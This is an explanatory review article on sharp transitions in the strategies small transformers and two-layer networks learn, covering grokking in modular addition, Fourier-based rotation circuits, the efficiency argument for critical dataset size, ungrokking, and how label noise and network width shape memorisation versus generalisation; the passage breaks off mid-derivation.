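# Sharp transitions in the reasoning strategies that small transformers learn

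## What a learned strategy is, and what makes a change of strategy sharp

A transformer is the kind of neural network that underlies today's large language models. Researchers also train transformers with only a few layers, from scratch, on a single made-up task such as adding or sorting numbers. These networks are small enough to analyze piece by piece, and researchers have found that two models that give the same answers may compute them by different methods. A slight change in training, sometimes only a different set of random starting weights, can determine which method a model learns.

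For example, in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to put sixteen different whole numbers in ascending order. Every run used the same data in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. After training, all the models sorted perfectly. The researchers then removed the second attention layer, one of the two parts that move information between positions in the sequence. Some models still sorted perfectly, while the rest got almost nothing right.

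The models that still worked after the cut had been using only one attention layer for the task. They failed on sequences longer than those in training, while the models that relied on both layers stayed almost perfect. The one-layer method also failed on runs of consecutive integers, even short ones, but random draws produce such runs so rarely that the measured accuracy did not suffer. However, when the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the one-layer method handled long inputs better than the two-layer method.

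The training data can also affect which strategy a model learns. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studied whether transformers can learn to tell if a path joins two points in a graph, which is a set of points with links between some of them. The paper proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this exactly if the graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest routes between its points, is at most 3^L steps, or nine steps for two layers. If most training graphs are within this limit, the model learns the exact algorithm. Graphs beyond the limit push it towards a rule of thumb based on how many links each point has. Standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm when the researchers kept the training graphs within the limit.

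A *strategy* is the internal method a trained model uses to get from input to answer, as distinct from its accuracy. A *training condition* is anything the experimenter sets before a run, such as the amount of data, the share of errors in it, or the width of the network. The *seed* is the random number that fixes a run's starting weights and, usually, the order of its data.

### From tokens to an answer

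The main model in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers. Its input consists of three tokens, the units in which a transformer processes text. These are the two numbers and an equals sign. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of 128 numbers, and the model adds another vector that marks the token's position. The attention layer has four heads that work in parallel. Each head gives the equals sign's position a weighted mix of the vectors at the other positions, with weights that depend on the tokens themselves. A feed-forward layer of 512 units then transforms the result. Each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The model then produces the *logits*, one score for each possible answer, and chooses the answer with the highest score.

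Training measures the model's error with a quantity called the *loss*. The model converts its logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. With 113 possible answers, a model that assigns them all equal probability has a loss of about 4.7, and one that assigns the correct answer a probability of 99% has a loss of about 0.01. The training procedure calculates how each weight affects the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this thousands of times. Only the answer counts towards the loss in the adding model, while every next token in the text counts in language models and in small transformers that write out intermediate steps.

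Many of these experiments also use *weight decay*, a penalty that shrinks the weights a little at every update. When two solutions fit the data equally well, weight decay favours the one with smaller weights, so it can influence which strategy the model learns even if the data stays the same.

Several much-cited results on modular addition in this literature come from two-layer networks that have no attention and so are not transformers. Experiments would have to test whether a result from one kind of network carries over to the other.

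### Why the problems are so artificial

Most of the experiments use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value called the modulus. Hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. One way to compute 8 + 6 modulo 12 is to add the numbers to get 14, then subtract 12 to get 2. Another is to add angles on the clock face. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. A third way is to look up the answer in a table of all 144 possible sums. Someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell which method had produced them.

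With modulus p there are p numbers, from 0 to p − 1, and p² possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues used p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs. They trained the model on 30% of these, about 3,830 pairs (the *training set*), and kept the rest out of training as the *test set*. A *memorising solution* stores the training answers and fails on the test set, while a *generalising solution* computes the rule and gives correct answers on both sets.

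Such a task is useful because the experimenter knows the correct rule, can list every input, and can tell for certain whether the model was trained on a given question, which is hardly possible with text from the internet. The experimenter can also control errors by replacing a share of the training answers, called the *label noise*, with random wrong ones. At 10% label noise, about 383 of those 3,830 answers would be wrong, and the experimenter would know which. If the finished model repeats one of them, it has stored that error.

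Nanda and colleagues point out that a single circuit (a group of parts that together carry out one computation) solves their task, while larger models combine many circuits to solve much harder problems. They add that even the small model took a lot of manual work to decode.

### Telling one strategy from another

You can't tell from a model's accuracy which strategy it uses, and sometimes you can't tell from its loss either. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) give an example in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, using chains of arithmetic modulo 97. A typical chain starts with the question 2 × 9 − 19, continues with the intermediate step 18 − 19, and ends with the answer 96, because −1 is equal to 96 modulo 97. A model could compute the answer from the intermediate step, or it could ignore that step and compute the answer directly from the question. Both methods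 give the same answer on correct chains, so a model trained only on correct chains can reach zero loss with either.

We can separate them with an *intervention*, which alters one part of the input, or of the model's own text, to see whether the answer changes. If we replace the 18 with 30, the step reads 30 − 19. An answer of 11 means that the model computes from the written step, which is *stepwise reasoning*. If the answer is still 96, the model computes from the question and ignores the step, which is *skip-step reasoning*. Wang and colleagues did this with random replacements on 1,000 test questions at a time and counted how often the answer stayed the same. One weakness is that a model trained only on correct chains has never seen a contradictory one, so the test measures its behaviour on unfamiliar input.

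The sorting models were split into two groups using *ablation*, which means removing part of the network. If the model fails without a part, the part is necessary. To show that it is also sufficient, the experimenter has to keep that part and remove everything else. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, ran both tests on modular-addition transformers that kept training under weight decay long after they had mastered the task. The number of internal dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but the number that had to be removed before the model failed rose steeply, because the models had built up spare copies of the same computation. So a part may have been contributing to the computation even if the model still works without it.

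*Frequency analysis* of the weights suits modular arithmetic in particular. Suppose a model represents the number a as a point on a circle, as a clock does. The point's coordinates are

cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p),

where k is a whole number, the frequency. As a runs from 0 to p − 1, each coordinate traces a wave that repeats k times. A Fourier transform splits any list of numbers into waves of this kind and gives the size of each. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to their model's embedding table, only 6 of the 56 distinct frequencies had any appreciable size, and the later parts of the model made real use of just 5 of those. A table of memorised answers would have no reason to favour a handful of frequencies. They then checked the finding by ablation. Deleting any one of the five from the logits raised the loss considerably, and deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

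Two models can also appear to use different strategies when they don't. Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers, with different seeds, to predict the next symbol in a random sequence of four symbols where each symbol depends only on the one before. Their weights had almost nothing in common, but each model used 3 of its 64 internal dimensions for the task, and those three dimensions carried nearly the same information in every model. Different weights are therefore weak evidence of different strategies. How different two methods look also depends on how closely one examines them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods for modular addition as distinct algorithms, while *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats them as two versions of one abstract procedure.

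### Three meanings of "sharp"

Papers in this field use "sharp" for three different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

A *transition during training* happens within a single training run. The best-known example is grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after the model has fitted its training data. The jump need not mark the moment when the strategy changes. Nanda and colleagues found that the mechanism behind it had been growing gradually for thousands of steps before the jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, gives the same account and adds that researchers typically derive measures of this hidden progress from the finished model, then apply them to earlier saved copies. These measures explain a jump after it has happened, but Nanda and colleagues concede that they have no general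 way to predict when one will come.

A *transition across conditions* is a difference between models rather than a change within one. The experimenter trains a series of models, each with slightly more noise, say, or slightly less data than the last, and compares them after training. Wang and colleagues did this by varying the rate of errors in the intermediate step. At low error rates the models followed the step, and beyond a threshold they increasingly ignored it. How sharp such a threshold looks depends partly on how closely the conditions are spaced. Their error rates included 1%, 5%, 10% and 30% with nothing in between, so a jump from one rate to the next shows only that the change lies somewhere between the two. The number of runs also matters. The sorting models differed completely even though they were trained under the same conditions, so an experimenter who does only one run per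 condition could mistake a difference between seeds for a threshold.

Finally, a score can jump while the strategy stays the same. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it gets all ten right about 11% of the time. At 0.9 per digit the figure is 35%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. Steady improvement on individual digits therefore looks like a sudden jump if only complete answers count. This is one reason why claims about emergence, the unforeseen appearance of abilities in larger models, depend on the choice of metric, as Zhong and colleagues note. In their own experiments, the strategy changes while the score stays the same. Models on both sides of their boundary add with perfect accuracy and differ only in their internal computation.

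Many of these papers call what they find a "phase transition". In physics, the term means a change from one state of matter to another as outside conditions pass a definite point. At normal pressure, for example, water boils at 100 °C, and its volume changes abruptly. A *phase diagram* shows which state results at each combination of conditions, such as temperature and pressure. Researchers draw similar diagrams for neural networks, with two training conditions on the axes and the learned strategy in place of the state of matter. Zhong and colleagues, for example, mapped how the learned strategy varies with network width and attention strength.

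The term "phase transition" is usually an analogy here. It means that a small change in a condition has a large effect, and papers that use it seldom show that the physical theory applies. Results from Wang and colleagues show at least one difference from physical transitions. When they mapped reasoning strategy against error rate and length of training, the boundaries were irregular and moved from one random seed to the next, whereas pure water at a given pressure always boils at the same temperature.

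## Amount of training data: memorising or computing in modular addition

A small transformer memorises the answers when it has few training examples, but it can learn to compute them by a rule when it has enough. Sometimes it learns the rule only after the long delay known as grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported in *Grokking*.

"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" describes transformers with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting the embeddings, trained to complete tables of equations of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ stands for an operation such as addition or division. Each number is a separate token, so the model starts with no information that 8 is close to 9. In the best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97. Modulo 97, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The model trained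 on half of the 9,312 possible equations.

The model answered almost all of the questions in the training half correctly in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half, it made hardly any progress before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get those questions right. The test loss rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000, so the model was giving the right answers less and less probability. A run stopped at step 50,000 would have produced a memorising model.

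Power and colleagues switched off weight decay for this run to show how late generalisation can begin, so a thousandfold delay is an extreme case. With more training data, test accuracy rose much sooner after training accuracy did.

The effect of the amount of data on the delay was measured on a different table, in which the model combines two reorderings of five objects. Five objects have 120 possible orderings, which makes 14,400 pairs. When the training set held between 25% and 30% of the table, each percentage point removed lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%, which compounds to five to eight times as long over five points. The time to fit the training questions stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to get shorter as the training set shrank.

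Test accuracy still reached 100%, so over this range the amount of data affected how long the models took to generalise, not whether they did. With even less data, failures are hard to interpret, because a model that fails may just need more training steps. More data doesn't always help. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, models trained on 95% of the table had still only memorised their training data after the 100,000 steps allowed.

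### Addition as rotation

Power and colleagues had a hint of what the generalising models were doing. When they drew a map of the output weights of a model trained on modular addition, the numbers lay around a circle. Nanda and colleagues then worked out the method in their one-layer transformer for addition modulo 113. For each frequency k that the model uses, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding table places a at the angle wa on a circle and b at the angle wb. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the two angles with the school formulas

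cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

The model now has the angle of the sum, which wraps around by itself as on a clock face. The output weights then compare this angle with that of every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

This equals 1 when c is the correct answer and is smaller for every other c. The model sums these values over its five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) to get the logit for c.

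A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 is 14 × 8 = 112 steps past the correct one on a circle of 113 steps. That is almost a full turn, so the wrong answer scores 0.998 and the correct one scores 1. The other four frequencies give that wrong answer −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the wrong one about 1.4.

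Nanda and colleagues tested this account against the model's internals. Of the 512 units in the feed-forward layer, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits across all questions and answers. The output weights take the sines and cosines from ten directions in the feed-forward layer, two for each frequency. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.7 that uniform guessing gives.

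### Three stages in one training run

Nanda and colleagues trained the model for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. Each update used all the training examples, so one epoch is also one step. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, and test accuracy came close to 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

To see what happened in between, they calculated two further losses throughout the run. The *restricted loss* keeps only the five key frequencies in the logits, so it falls once the rotation method starts to work. The *excluded loss* removes those frequencies and measures the error on the training questions. It is low while the model can answer from memory and rises as the model comes to depend on rotation. The run falls into three stages:

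| Stage | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The ordinary training and test curves stayed flat during the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, while the model shifted from recalling answers to computing them by rotation on questions it already answered correctly. The sum of its squared weights fell gradually during this stage and steeply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drove the change. Test accuracy jumped only during cleanup, when the rotation circuit was already in place and weight decay was removing what the model had memorised.

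A small simulation in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) helps explain how a gradual change can produce a jump. It uses two fixed lookup tables. One gives the right answer to every question, while the other is right on the training questions and confidently wrong on the test questions. Training adjusts only how much each table counts. Both tables give the same answer to a training question, so the loss barely changes as one table counts for more and the other for less.

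On a test question, the two tables support different answers. Suppose the memorising table gives its wrong answer a logit of 10, and there are 113 possible answers. If the other table gives the right answer a logit of 4, the model assigns it a probability of 0.2%. At 8 the probability is 12%, and at 12 it is 88%. Most of the growth in this logit therefore has little visible effect, until it passes 10 and the right answer becomes the most probable. In a real network the memorised part also shrinks, which makes this change quicker. In one transformer run that Varma and colleagues followed, the rotation part was contributing more than the memorised part to the correct logits by step 1,500, but the test loss didn't begin to fall until about step 3,500.

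### Why more data favours the rule

Varma and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, propose that *efficiency* explains why training would replace a solution that already fits the training data perfectly. Once a model gets every training question right, it can still lower its loss by scaling up its logits, which makes it more certain of its answers. That normally takes larger weights, and weight decay penalises the sum of their squares. (The square root of this sum is the *weight norm*.) A solution is more efficient if it produces equally large logits with a smaller norm. Training can then lower the total of loss and penalty by strengthening the more efficient solution and weakening the other, without changing the model's answers to the training questions.

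The amount of training data matters because a memorising solution has to store every new example, which increases its weight norm. The rotation method already gives the right answer to new examples, so its norm can stay the same as the training set grows.

Some invented numbers show where this leads. Suppose that storing one example adds 1 to the sum of squared weights, and that the rotation method costs 800 in total. With 400 examples, memorising costs 400 and is the cheaper solution. With 1,600 examples it costs 1,600, and rotation is cheaper. The costs are equal at 800 examples, which is the *critical dataset size* in this example. In general, let D be the number of examples, m the cost of storing one, G the cost of the rule and λ the strength of weight decay. The two penalties are proportional to λmD and λG, and they are equal when

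D = G/m.

Because λ cancels out, the strength of weight decay should not change the critical size. A critical size exists as long as the weight penalty for memorising eventually exceeds the penalty for the rule, even without the linear growth assumed here. If the whole addition table is small enough, that may never happen.

Efficiency alone doesn't produce a delay, since the rule must also take longer to learn than the individual answers. In the simulation with two lookup tables, the test loss fell together with the training loss when both solutions could develop equally fast. When the rule was the less efficient solution, the test loss never fell. Varma and colleagues leave open why the rule is slower to learn in real networks.

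### Testing the crossing

They checked the premise on one-layer transformers almost identical to Nanda's, again with addition modulo 113. They got models that only memorise by replacing all the training answers with random ones, which leaves no rule to learn. They got models that only compute by training on large datasets and keeping the models in which rotation accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. To produce the same logits, the memorising models needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, but the computing models did not.

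However, results varied widely between seeds, and some memorising models were more efficient than some computing ones. Random answers may also make memorising real sums look less efficient than it is, because a model can store 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as a single fact only if they have the same answer.

A more surprising prediction is that a model that has already learned the rule should switch to memorising if it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues trained models on all 12,769 pairs until they answered every pair correctly, then continued training on a small part of the same pairs. The models already answer the remaining pairs correctly, so they have no errors to correct. But if the remaining set is below the critical size, memorising it takes smaller weights than computing the rule, so weight decay should push the models towards memorising.

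Varma and colleagues continued training the models on reduced sets of 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds at each of seven sizes. On the smallest sets, training accuracy stayed at 100%, but accuracy on the removed pairs collapsed, even though the models had earlier been trained on them. They call this *ungrokking*. In a further experiment they varied the strength of weight decay, and the curves of final accuracy against dataset size nearly coincided, as the cancellation of λ predicts. They repeated the experiment on nine other tasks. Accuracy fell on many of them, often to nearly zero, and the dataset size at which it fell usually did not depend on weight decay.

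Varma and colleagues describe ungrokking as a special case of how networks typically forget after training on new material, although here the researchers only removed examples.

The theory makes a less definite prediction close to the critical size. Training might settle on one solution, or on a mixture that gets some of the test questions right. Which of these has the lower weight penalty depends on how the penalty grows with a solution's contribution to the logits. If doubling the contribution doubles the penalty, relying entirely on the more efficient solution gives the lowest penalty. If doubling it quadruples the penalty, a mixture gives a lower penalty, because two equally efficient solutions at half strength together incur half the penalty of one at full strength.

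Varma and colleagues trained 200 models from scratch, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six finished with clear partial generalisation, one of them at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before reaching 100%. In one run with 1,532 examples, accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million before rising to 100%. Mixtures of memorising and computing do occur, then, but few runs ended in one, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen dataset sizes at which chance differences between seeds could leave the two evenly matched.

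These runs also show that the critical size depends on whether the model has already learned the rule. Models that had first learned it ended at about 70% accuracy when 800–1,000 examples remained, while a model trained from scratch needed about 2,000 examples to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues accordingly call the critical size an "oversimplified concept". On small datasets, the models that started with the rule also reached a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so the models trained from scratch had missed a better solution. The amount of data that makes the rule more efficient than memorising can therefore be well below the amount a new model needs to learn it.

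The change looks sharper in accuracy than in the logits. Across the ungrokking runs, the ratio of the rotation logit to the memorised logit changed smoothly with dataset size, over six orders of magnitude. But accuracy is very sensitive to this ratio when the two logits are close, so most of the visible change falls within a narrow range of dataset sizes. The jump across dataset sizes therefore has much the same explanation as the jump during training.

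The main problem with the efficiency argument is that it depends on weight decay, which Power and colleagues did not use in their best-known run. Nanda's models, however, generalised late only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent may also favour solutions with small weights, though more slowly than weight decay does, but they did not test this. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay in generalisation to the size of the weights, including the starting weights, and they removed the delay from arithmetic tasks.

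### How the frequencies form

The efficiency argument assumes the rotation method. Two papers from 2026 examine why training produces waves in the weights, both using two-layer networks without attention.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a network with 512 hidden units and a modulus of 23, which allows 11 distinct frequencies. Each unit's random starting weights are a mixture of all 11, but after training each unit has only one. In a simplified version of the network, they proved that the frequencies within a unit strengthen independently while the weights are small. A frequency strengthens faster if it is already strong and if its waves in the input and output weights are well aligned. They compare the process to a lottery in which the starting weights are the tickets.

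Once the waves are aligned, each frequency grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its current size, so a small lead widens quickly. For example, if two frequencies start at sizes 0.02 and 0.01 and follow dx/dt = x², with constants left out, then after 49 units of time the larger has reached 1 while the smaller is still just below 0.02. The ratio between them has grown from 2 to about 50.

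Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that this analysis describes the weights as waves from the outset and so assumes part of what it should explain. They start from the training data instead. If a is fixed, the correct answer is b shifted by a. Shifting a wave gives another wave of the same frequency, whereas shifting a single spike gives an entirely different pattern, with the spike somewhere else. Early updates therefore act on each frequency almost separately, which makes waves the natural building blocks for this task.

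The same calculation predicts different building blocks for other tasks. For XOR, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary, it predicts patterns of plus and minus ones instead of waves, and the trained network developed these patterns. This supports the calculation more strongly than another success on addition would, because the answer for addition was already known.

In this account weight decay determines which units survive. Adding it to the simplified equation gives

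dx/dt = x² − λx,

so a frequency grows only if its size is above λ. With λ = 0.015, the frequency that starts at 0.02 grows and the one at 0.01 dies out. In the full network of 2,000 units, most units shrank towards zero, and the few that grew were dominated by one frequency. Without weight decay the network memorised its training set and failed on the test questions, even though it had trained on 80% of the table (with a tenth of the answers wrong). With too much weight decay it learned nothing. The finding that the strength of weight decay doesn't affect the critical size can therefore hold only within limits.

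Wang, Yao and colleagues also tested whether their equations could predict each unit's final frequency. In a network of 50 units with modulus 7, about half the units developed a dominant frequency, and the prediction was correct for 93% of those. Modulus 7 has only three distinct frequencies, though, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

Both papers confirm that units specialise in single frequencies and that weight decay suppresses the rest. He and colleagues also observed grokking in their own network, trained on 75% of the 529 pairs, but it differed from Nanda's account. The memorising solution in He's network was already made of waves, with several frequencies growing in each unit at different speeds, whereas the key frequencies played no part in memorisation in Nanda's transformer. Generalisation in He's network consisted largely of strengthening the leading frequency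 and pruning the others.

If that is also true of transformers, it is a problem for the explanation of grokking as a competition between two circuits, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives. Varma and colleagues state that their account of the sharp jump assumes that no solutions exist between the two. Their measurements can't rule out such solutions, because the team subtracts the rotation part from the logits and counts everything left as memorisation.

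The other difference is in how the weights changed. In Nanda's run, they had been shrinking for thousands of epochs before the test loss fell. In He's run, they were still growing while the test loss dropped sharply, and weight decay dominated only from about step 10,000, during a slow final improvement. The test loss can therefore drop without a falling weight norm.

It isn't clear whether the lack of attention explains these differences, since the modulus, the share of data and the strength of weight decay also differed. He's network also adds the vectors for its two inputs at the start, so it can't distinguish 3 + 5 from 5 + 3. It gets a test question right whenever it has memorised the same sum in reverse order, which makes some of its test questions less new than they appear. Taking both sets of measurements on the same network would help to show whether the lack of attention is responsible.

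Neither theory yet predicts the critical dataset size. He and colleagues derive their growth equations for training on the complete table, while Wang, Yao and colleagues estimate the error from training on only a fraction α of it. When all the answers are correct, their bound on the variance of this error is proportional to (1 − α)/α, which is 0.25 at 80% of the table and about 2.3 at 30%. The push towards the right frequencies can therefore be much noisier with less data, which may partly explain why generalisation takes longer. However, the estimate applies only while the weights are small, and whether the network memorises or computes depends on what happens after they have grown.

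## Wrong answers in the training data: learning the rule, the errors or both

A model that repeats a wrong training answer must have stored it, because the rule gives a different one. The share of wrong answers that a model repeats therefore shows how much it has memorised, even if its test accuracy is perfect.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, mapped what networks learn from modular addition with label noise. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, returned to the question with a wide range of network sizes. The main results of both papers come from two-layer networks without attention, not from transformers.

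### A training set with 1,646 wrong answers

Doshi's standard network has 500 hidden units and adds modulo 97, so there are 9,409 possible pairs of inputs. At a data fraction of α = 0.5, the training set holds 4,704 of them. At a label noise of ξ = 0.35, 1,646 of those pairs have a random answer and the other 3,058 have the correct answer. All the test answers are correct.

A network that learned only the rule would score 100% on the test set but only about 65% on its own training set. (About 17 of the 1,646 random answers happen to be right, which adds a fraction of a point to the training score.) A network that learned the rule and also memorised every error would score 100% on both. A network that only memorised its training set would score 100% on it and about 1% on the test set, the same as guessing.

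With α and ξ fixed at these values, the outcome depended on the strength of weight decay. Without weight decay, the network scored close to 100% on both the training and test sets, which Doshi and colleagues call *coexistence*. At a strength of 5, it still passed the test but repeated only some of the errors in the training data. They call this *partial inversion* because test accuracy is higher than training accuracy, the reverse of the usual order. At 15, training accuracy levelled off near 65%. This is *full inversion*, in which the network gives the correct sum even for pairs that it was trained to get wrong.

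| Regime | Learns the rule | Learns the errors | Test accuracy | Training accuracy at ξ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | yes | yes | at least 90% | at least 90% |
| Partial inversion | yes | some | at least 90% | 70–90% |
| Full inversion | yes | no | at least 90% | below 70% |
| Memorisation | no | yes | below 90% | at least 90% |
| Forgetting or confusion | no | no | below 90% | below 90% |

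Doshi and colleagues drew a phase diagram for each strength of weight decay by training networks at every combination of 17 data fractions and 19 noise levels. With more data, the networks could learn the rule despite more noise. With very little data or very high noise, they memorised all the training answers, right and wrong, and scored at chance on the test set. Partial inversion appeared even without weight decay if the training set was large enough.

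The borders on these maps depend partly on the chosen cut-offs. The 70% in the table is 105% minus the noise level, five points above the training accuracy of a network that has learned only the rule. A network with 90% training accuracy counts as coexistence, although it may have missed more than a quarter of the errors. The definitions overlap at low noise. With ξ = 0.05, a network that has learned none of the errors still scores about 95% on its training set, which meets the requirements for both coexistence and full inversion.

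### Why weight decay changes the outcome

According to the efficiency argument of Varma and colleagues, the strength of weight decay should not affect the amount of data at which the rule starts to need smaller weights than memorising. That argument compares two solutions that both fit the training set perfectly. When the training set contains wrong answers, a network can also leave some of them unlearned. It then doesn't need the weights that would store those errors, but its loss on those examples is high. Stronger weight decay increases the penalty those weights would add and leaves the loss on the examples unchanged, so at some strength ignoring the errors gives a lower total loss. This extends the efficiency argument to a case that Varma and colleagues did not test, but it fits the order of Doshi's regimes.

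Stronger weight decay also let Doshi's networks generalise from less data, which the efficiency argument does not predict. This may be partly because each network trained for only 2,000 steps, so any that would have generalised later were counted as memorising. Liu and Lu found that networks trained with the AdamW optimiser, which Doshi and colleagues also used, tended to generalise sooner under stronger weight decay.

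At a weight decay of 20, Doshi's network first learned the rule and ignored the errors, as it did at 15. Both accuracies then fell to chance as the weights shrank towards zero. Doshi and colleagues call this *forgetting* and trace it to the network's hidden units, which square their input. Near the rule solution, the gradients that counteract weight decay depend on a high power of the weights, so they fade faster than the decay does as the weights shrink. Networks with the more common ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, did not forget this way.

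*Dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, had a similar effect to weight decay at moderate rates. The rule needs at most 49 frequencies, so a network of 500 units can have about ten units for each, and losing a few does little harm, whereas stored errors have no spare copies. At very high dropout rates, so few units remain active that the network can neither learn the rule nor store all the errors, a state that Doshi and colleagues call *confusion*.

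Without weight decay, networks don't always learn the rule from noisy data. Doshi's main experiments use squared error as the loss. With the logarithmic loss common in this field, the networks needed much more regularisation, and inversion occurred only in a narrow band of weight decay. Wang, Yao and colleagues also used the logarithmic loss, and trained their network on data in which a tenth of the answers were wrong. Without weight decay, it failed the test. With a little, it learned both the rule and the errors, and with more it learned only the rule.

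### Units that compute and units that store

Each hidden unit has three lists of 97 weights, one for the possible values of a, one for those of b and one for the possible answers. In the rotation method, every list is a wave of a single frequency. Doshi and colleagues used the *inverse participation ratio* (IPR), a measure borrowed from physics, to check how close each unit comes to this. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of the list's total squared size that belong to the components of its Fourier transform, then

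IPR = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A list with everything in one component scores 1, a list split evenly between two scores 0.5, and a list spread evenly over all 97 scores about 0.01. A unit's IPR is the average score of its three lists.

The units in the coexistence network fell into a high-IPR group and a low-IPR group. When Doshi and colleagues removed units one at a time, starting with the lowest IPR, the network gradually stopped repeating the wrong answers but still got the test questions and the correctly labelled training questions right. Its overall training accuracy fell to about 65%. When they started with the highest IPR instead, test accuracy fell while the network continued to repeat the wrong answers. This is good evidence that the periodic, high-IPR units carry the rule and the others carry most of the errors.

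With more weight decay, fewer units had a low score, and in full inversion almost none did. In partial inversion, removing the periodic units made the network repeat more of the wrong answers. It had already stored those errors, but the periodic units had outweighed them.

The logits show the same competition. For a pair with a wrong label, the network typically gave high scores to both the correct sum and the wrong label. In coexistence the wrong label scored higher, in partial inversion the two scores were similar, and in full inversion the correct sum scored much higher. A small change in their relative scores can therefore change many of the network's answers at once.

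With enough weight decay, the network can learn both the rule and the errors, then lose the errors later in the same run. Accuracy is high on both the training and test sets after grokking, but training accuracy then suddenly falls from 100% to 100(1 − ξ)%, or 65% in the example, while test accuracy stays high. In Nanda's transformer, weight decay also removed memorised answers after the rule had formed, but those answers were all correct, so removing them could not lower training accuracy.

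### Wider networks and double descent

Liu and Lu trained networks of nine widths, from 17 to 4,097 hidden units, on half of the 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113. They used ReLU units and the logarithmic loss, and trained for 200,000 passes through the data. As width increased, test error rose to a peak and then fell, a pattern known as *double descent*.

The peak is near the width at which a network can just fit all its training answers, including the wrong ones. Narrower networks can't store all the errors and often give the correct sum for a mislabelled pair. Near the peak, learning the rule and storing the errors compete for limited capacity. Wider networks have room for both, and their test accuracy improves with width even though they repeat every error. In Doshi's terms, widening the network leads from inversion to coexistence, with poor generalisation in between.

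Weight decay limits how much of its capacity a network can use, so stronger weight decay moved the peak to larger widths. A network that stores every error under weak decay may ignore them under strong decay. Test accuracy kept rising with width in ReLU networks but levelled off in networks with squaring units. Similarly, Doshi and colleagues had found that increasing the width from 500 to 5,000 greatly improved ReLU networks and made squaring networks slightly worse. Liu and Lu used one random seed by default, so their curves show little about how much the position of the peak varies between runs.

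A network that can't represent the errors doesn't show the pattern. Liu and Lu tested a version that, like He's network, can't distinguish 3 + 5 from 5 + 3, so it can't store a different wrong answer for each. Its test accuracy varied irregularly with width. When they gave both orders the same wrong answer, wide networks again stored every error and learned the rule.

A similar dip can occur during a single training run. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), test accuracy dipped with 10% label noise and dipped more with 20%, but it did not dip when all the labels were correct.

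### Wrong answers first

In Liu and Lu's experiments, accuracy on the wrong labels rose earlier than accuracy on the correct ones, although one might expect a network to learn the regular examples before the exceptions. Accuracy rose in this order in narrow and wide networks and with several training procedures, and the gap was larger when there were fewer wrong labels.

Wang, Yao and colleagues offer an explanation based on counting. Take two training pairs that share a number, such as 3 + 5 and 3 + 9. If both answers are correct they must differ, so an update that links the number 3 to one answer does nothing for the other pair. A wrong answer is random and can coincide with the answer to another pair that contains a 3. When it does, both pairs push the weights for 3 towards the same answer. If training covers the whole table, a wrongly labelled pair has on average

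2(1 − 1/p)

such partners, and a correctly labelled pair has

2ξ(1 − 1/p).

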